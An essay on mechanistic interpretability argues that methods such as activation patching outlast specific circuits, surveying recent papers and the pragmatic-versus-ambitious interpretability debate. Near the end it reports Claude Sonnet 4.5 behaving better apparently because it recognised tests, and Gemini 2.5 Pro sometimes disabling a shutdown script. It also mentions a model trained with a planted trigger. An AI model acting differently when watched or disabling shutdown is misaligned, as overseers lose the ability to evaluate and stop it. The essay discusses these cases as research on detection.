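*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, comes close to claiming that methods outlast findings across the whole field. It argues that when researchers study a model very different from future systems, most of what they learn about that model has little direct use for AI safety, but they do learn which methods work. In the team's own research, for example, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found features that seem to respond to whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. The team values this result more as evidence that SAEs can uncover things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about made-up answers.

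Nanda made a similar judgement about circuits in 2024, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Nanda called activation patching "a core mech interp technique" and logit attribution "a really powerful technique". But work on circuits for narrow tasks, very popular in 2023, had gone somewhat out of fashion, and Nanda saw little value in more manual studies of small models. Nanda still found three directions promising: circuits made of SAE features, circuits for real tasks in larger models, and automated circuit discovery. Nanda helped develop several of the methods, so the verdict is not neutral, and Nanda has since written that the list badly needs updating.

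Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object task shows how a method can matter independently of the circuit it was used to find. In early to mid-2022, most mechanistic interpretability research concerned toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The paper showed that patching could be used to find a circuit for a nontrivial behaviour in a real language model, and many researchers then tried patching on other behaviours. It was also one of the first papers in the field to appear at a leading machine learning conference, which made the subject more respectable among academics.

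The circuit itself has held up less well. Tests using causal scrubbing, a stricter method that these results helped inspire, suggested that the circuit leaves out important parts of the mechanism. How well the circuit matches the model also depends heavily on the metric, since it reproduces the model's average logit difference but not the differences on many individual sentences. Matching the average is a reasonable goal for explaining why the model usually succeeds, but a poor one for explaining its failures.

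An explanation can score highly and still leave out much of a model's ability. Suppose random guessing gives a prediction loss of 10, the full model gives 2, and the part of the model that researchers can explain gives 2.5. The explanation then recovers 7.5 / 8, or 94%, of the improvement over guessing. But a much smaller model might also reach 2.5, so the missing 6% could include everything the larger model can do that the smaller one can't. This problem affects circuit research in general and is most serious for abilities that only the best models have.

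### Which came first?

Work on both methods began before the well-known language-model circuits were described. The logit lens dates from 2020, and its extension to separate layers from 2021. Vig and colleagues, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts, published their patching experiments in 2020. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, and the indirect-object circuit followed in 2022.

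Still, work on the circuits spread and refined the methods. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, and their early mistakes with averages showed how much results depend on the replacement value. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) credits activation patching to Vig and colleagues but adapts its metric from Wang and colleagues, replacing the two names with sets of French and English tokens.

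### Patching in 2026

That study examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during training. After three particular Latin words, the model switches from English to French. Patching showed that many attention heads in early layers combine the words into a signal, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. The last MLP layer, which turns the signal into French output, accounts for about 63%. A short list of important heads would therefore explain little of this behaviour.

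*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) took patching beyond text, to two models that accept both speech and writing. It tested them on questions with two possible answers where the recording contradicted the text, and used a form of attribution patching to find the components that mattered for each kind of input. Ablating the text components raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 18–44% to 67–95%, depending on the model and the type of question. The circuits contained 10% of the ranked components in one model and 20% in the other, so they were not small.

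Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They changed words in the instructions, such as "left" to "right", and compared activation patching with attribution patching, its faster approximation. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.95 in one model but only 0.09 in the other. Researchers can apply attribution patching to a new kind of model, but they can't assume it will remain accurate.

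In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a three-layer transformer trained to work through arithmetic in hidden vectors instead of written steps. On two-step problems, they corrupted the second number and then restored the residual stream at one position at a time. Restoring it just before the hidden steps brought accuracy back to as much as 100%. Restoring it at the first hidden step recovered about 80%, and at later steps eventually nothing, which suggests the model had done the relevant work early. On problems with four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results with the logit lens, so the model did not seem to work through every step in turn.

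In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used patching to test whether models handle related grammatical constructions the same way. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked". Across seven constructions with this kind of link, the same few attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B carried the information. They found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. Patching also gave consistent results on new vocabulary, while the results of distributed alignment search varied considerably.

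Five studies are too few to show how common patching is, but they show that it works outside the setting of the early circuits. Several of them also use it much as Wang and colleagues did, to trace a behaviour to particular heads and layers. They provide less evidence for logit attribution; the most similar method among them is the logit lens in Liang and Pan's study. Researchers are still looking for circuits, though manual work on small models may have become less common.

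### Why methods travel further

Activation patching requires a model whose activations researchers can read and overwrite, a pair of inputs, and a number that measures the behaviour. The procedure does not depend on names, English or even text. A circuit, by contrast, describes one model doing one task on one family of prompts. Head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small, but the head in the same position in another model may do something different.

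The comparison also slightly favors methods. Researchers improve a method that gives misleading results and keep its name, but when a circuit fails a stricter test, they conclude that it was incomplete. Activation patching, for example, has kept its name through changes to the corrupted prompts, the metric and the number of layers patched at once.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on long written reasoning, complex environments and models that act as agents. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, choosing each one partly at random. One patch can change all the text that follows, and gradients can't pass through the random choices, which rules out ordinary attribution patching across the whole process. Summarising such behaviour in one number is also much harder than comparing the logits of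 two names.

### Findings that lasted

Induction heads are the best counterexample to the claim that the methods outlasted the circuits. They are defined by what they do, so researchers can look for them in any transformer. Wang and colleagues found them in the indirect-object circuit, and Hanna and colleagues found two of the same heads in the greater-than circuit. Nanda considers the idea very important to know, but thinks no important work in the field has properly built on the longer induction heads paper that followed Elhage and colleagues' work.

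Copy suppression is another lasting finding, and it began with a puzzle in the indirect-object circuit. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why. According to Nanda's reading list, a later paper by McDougall, Conmy, Rushing and colleagues showed that the head suppresses copying in text generally. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared before, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. This improves the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

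Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair. If researchers remove a head that was predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it subtracts less from the logit of "Mary". When the researchers kept only the head's copy suppression, about 77% of its effect remained. They found no examples of the head doing anything else, so the other 23% is unexplained. Nanda, who supervised the project, says the project comes closest to really understanding one component across all the text a model was trained on.

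The methods rely on findings like these. Conmy and colleagues used known circuits to check automated circuit discovery, and Makelov and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Self-repair, which researchers discovered partly through the backup heads in that circuit, now helps them interpret patching results. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest it may explain some surprising negative effects in the last layers of their robot models.

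### Circuits on other prompts

Circuits can also carry over to new settings. Nainani and colleagues added one or two extra mentions of "Mary" to the indirect-object prompts and found that the new circuits kept all the original heads. By their count, the original circuit has 110 connections and each extra "Mary" adds 10, so the overlaps in connections are 92% (110/120) and 85% (110/130).

The search began with the original circuit and restored connections to it, which made a high overlap more likely. But the researchers repeated the path patching across all the model's heads and found no new ones with a substantial effect, so the starting point can't fully explain the overlap. The enlarged circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on ordinary prompts.

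The heads carried over better than the explanation of what they do. That explanation doesn't account for the model's usual success when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that the order of the names matters. The average logit difference was 2.83 when the correct name came first in the sentence and 1.20 when it came second. Head 2.2, which records what the preceding token was, attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first. This may be part of the mechanism, but the researchers left a full account for later work. Their study covers one task in one small model.

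### Circuits during training and in larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found nearly the reverse, that the heads changed while the algorithm stayed much the same. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 copies of each model while training it on 300 billion tokens. For four simple tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, they looked for circuits in every saved copy of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the smallest circuit they could that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

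The researchers then scored the heads in each circuit for known roles, including induction and copy suppression. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Model size made little difference to when either type appeared.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head that predicted the next item in sequences, such as "12" after "11", lost that role late in training, just as a different head took it up. The model's performance hardly changed. A circuit diagram can therefore go out of date if developers keep training the model.

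Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survived these changes by working out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measuring each of its steps at earlier checkpoints. In one comparison, they measured the S-inhibition heads' effect through the name movers against that of all the earlier heads that could influence the name movers. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and the heads that write the answer accounted for over 70%. These figures stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in larger models.

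The circuits still differed between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, but those in the larger models did. Copy suppression heads improved performance on the task in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

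This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out, but it covers only one simple task in one family of models trained on the same data. The measures also came from the finished circuit, so they could show whether its steps were present earlier in training but might miss an additional mechanism. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider variety of algorithms.

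### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

How much the loss of a circuit matters depends partly on researchers' goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the ambition as an MRI precise enough to reveal everything inside an AI model. Finding better circuits would be progress towards that goal, and methods would only be a means to it. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely.

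*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the same change for Nanda's team. Progress towards full reverse engineering had disappointed the team. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made it hard to get clean results from interventions. The team now advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task where they can measure progress today, and try the simplest methods first. It still supports full reverse engineering as one approach among several.

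The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because it had learned to recognise tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses this case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to show that a simple method can beat more complex ones. The direction could also have included some concept of misbehaviour, and subtracting that would have raised the rate by itself. The team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it.

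The pragmatic position gives patching only limited support. Its recommended first methods are prompting, steering, training simple classifiers on activations, reading the model's written reasoning, and forcing the first words of the model's answer. The list doesn't include activation patching or logit attribution. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read the model's reasoning and concluded that the instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team does compare designing a careful patching experiment to choosing a precise edit to a prompt.

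A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that people who don't know why a safety measure works can't tell when it will stop working, and that deeper understanding is more likely to apply to future systems that differ from current ones.

Gao also thinks circuits are getting better. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't explain the MLP layers. Gao's team trained new models with very few connections, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The team's test was also somewhat stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of averages over task sentences. However, these models were built to be easy to understand. Gao expects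 researchers can extend the approach to existing models, but this is a guess. Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures available.

One commenter on Gao's post thinks complete understanding is unattainable, because a person can't hold all the detail in a large model, and being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter had once hoped for good but imperfect explanations, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. That is a good reason to expect easier experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations will be short enough to be useful.

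The pragmatic position has critics too. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that need fewer resources, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. An author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* who had long been sceptical of the field welcomed the change and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position, agreeing with the pragmatists that research needs grounding in actual behaviour but arguing that both sides miss something.

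Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also says practical tasks don't have to crowd out understanding, because a task can be to test a prediction that follows from an explanation. It suggests, for example, writing inputs that should trick the model if the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 with their sentences that repeat both names.
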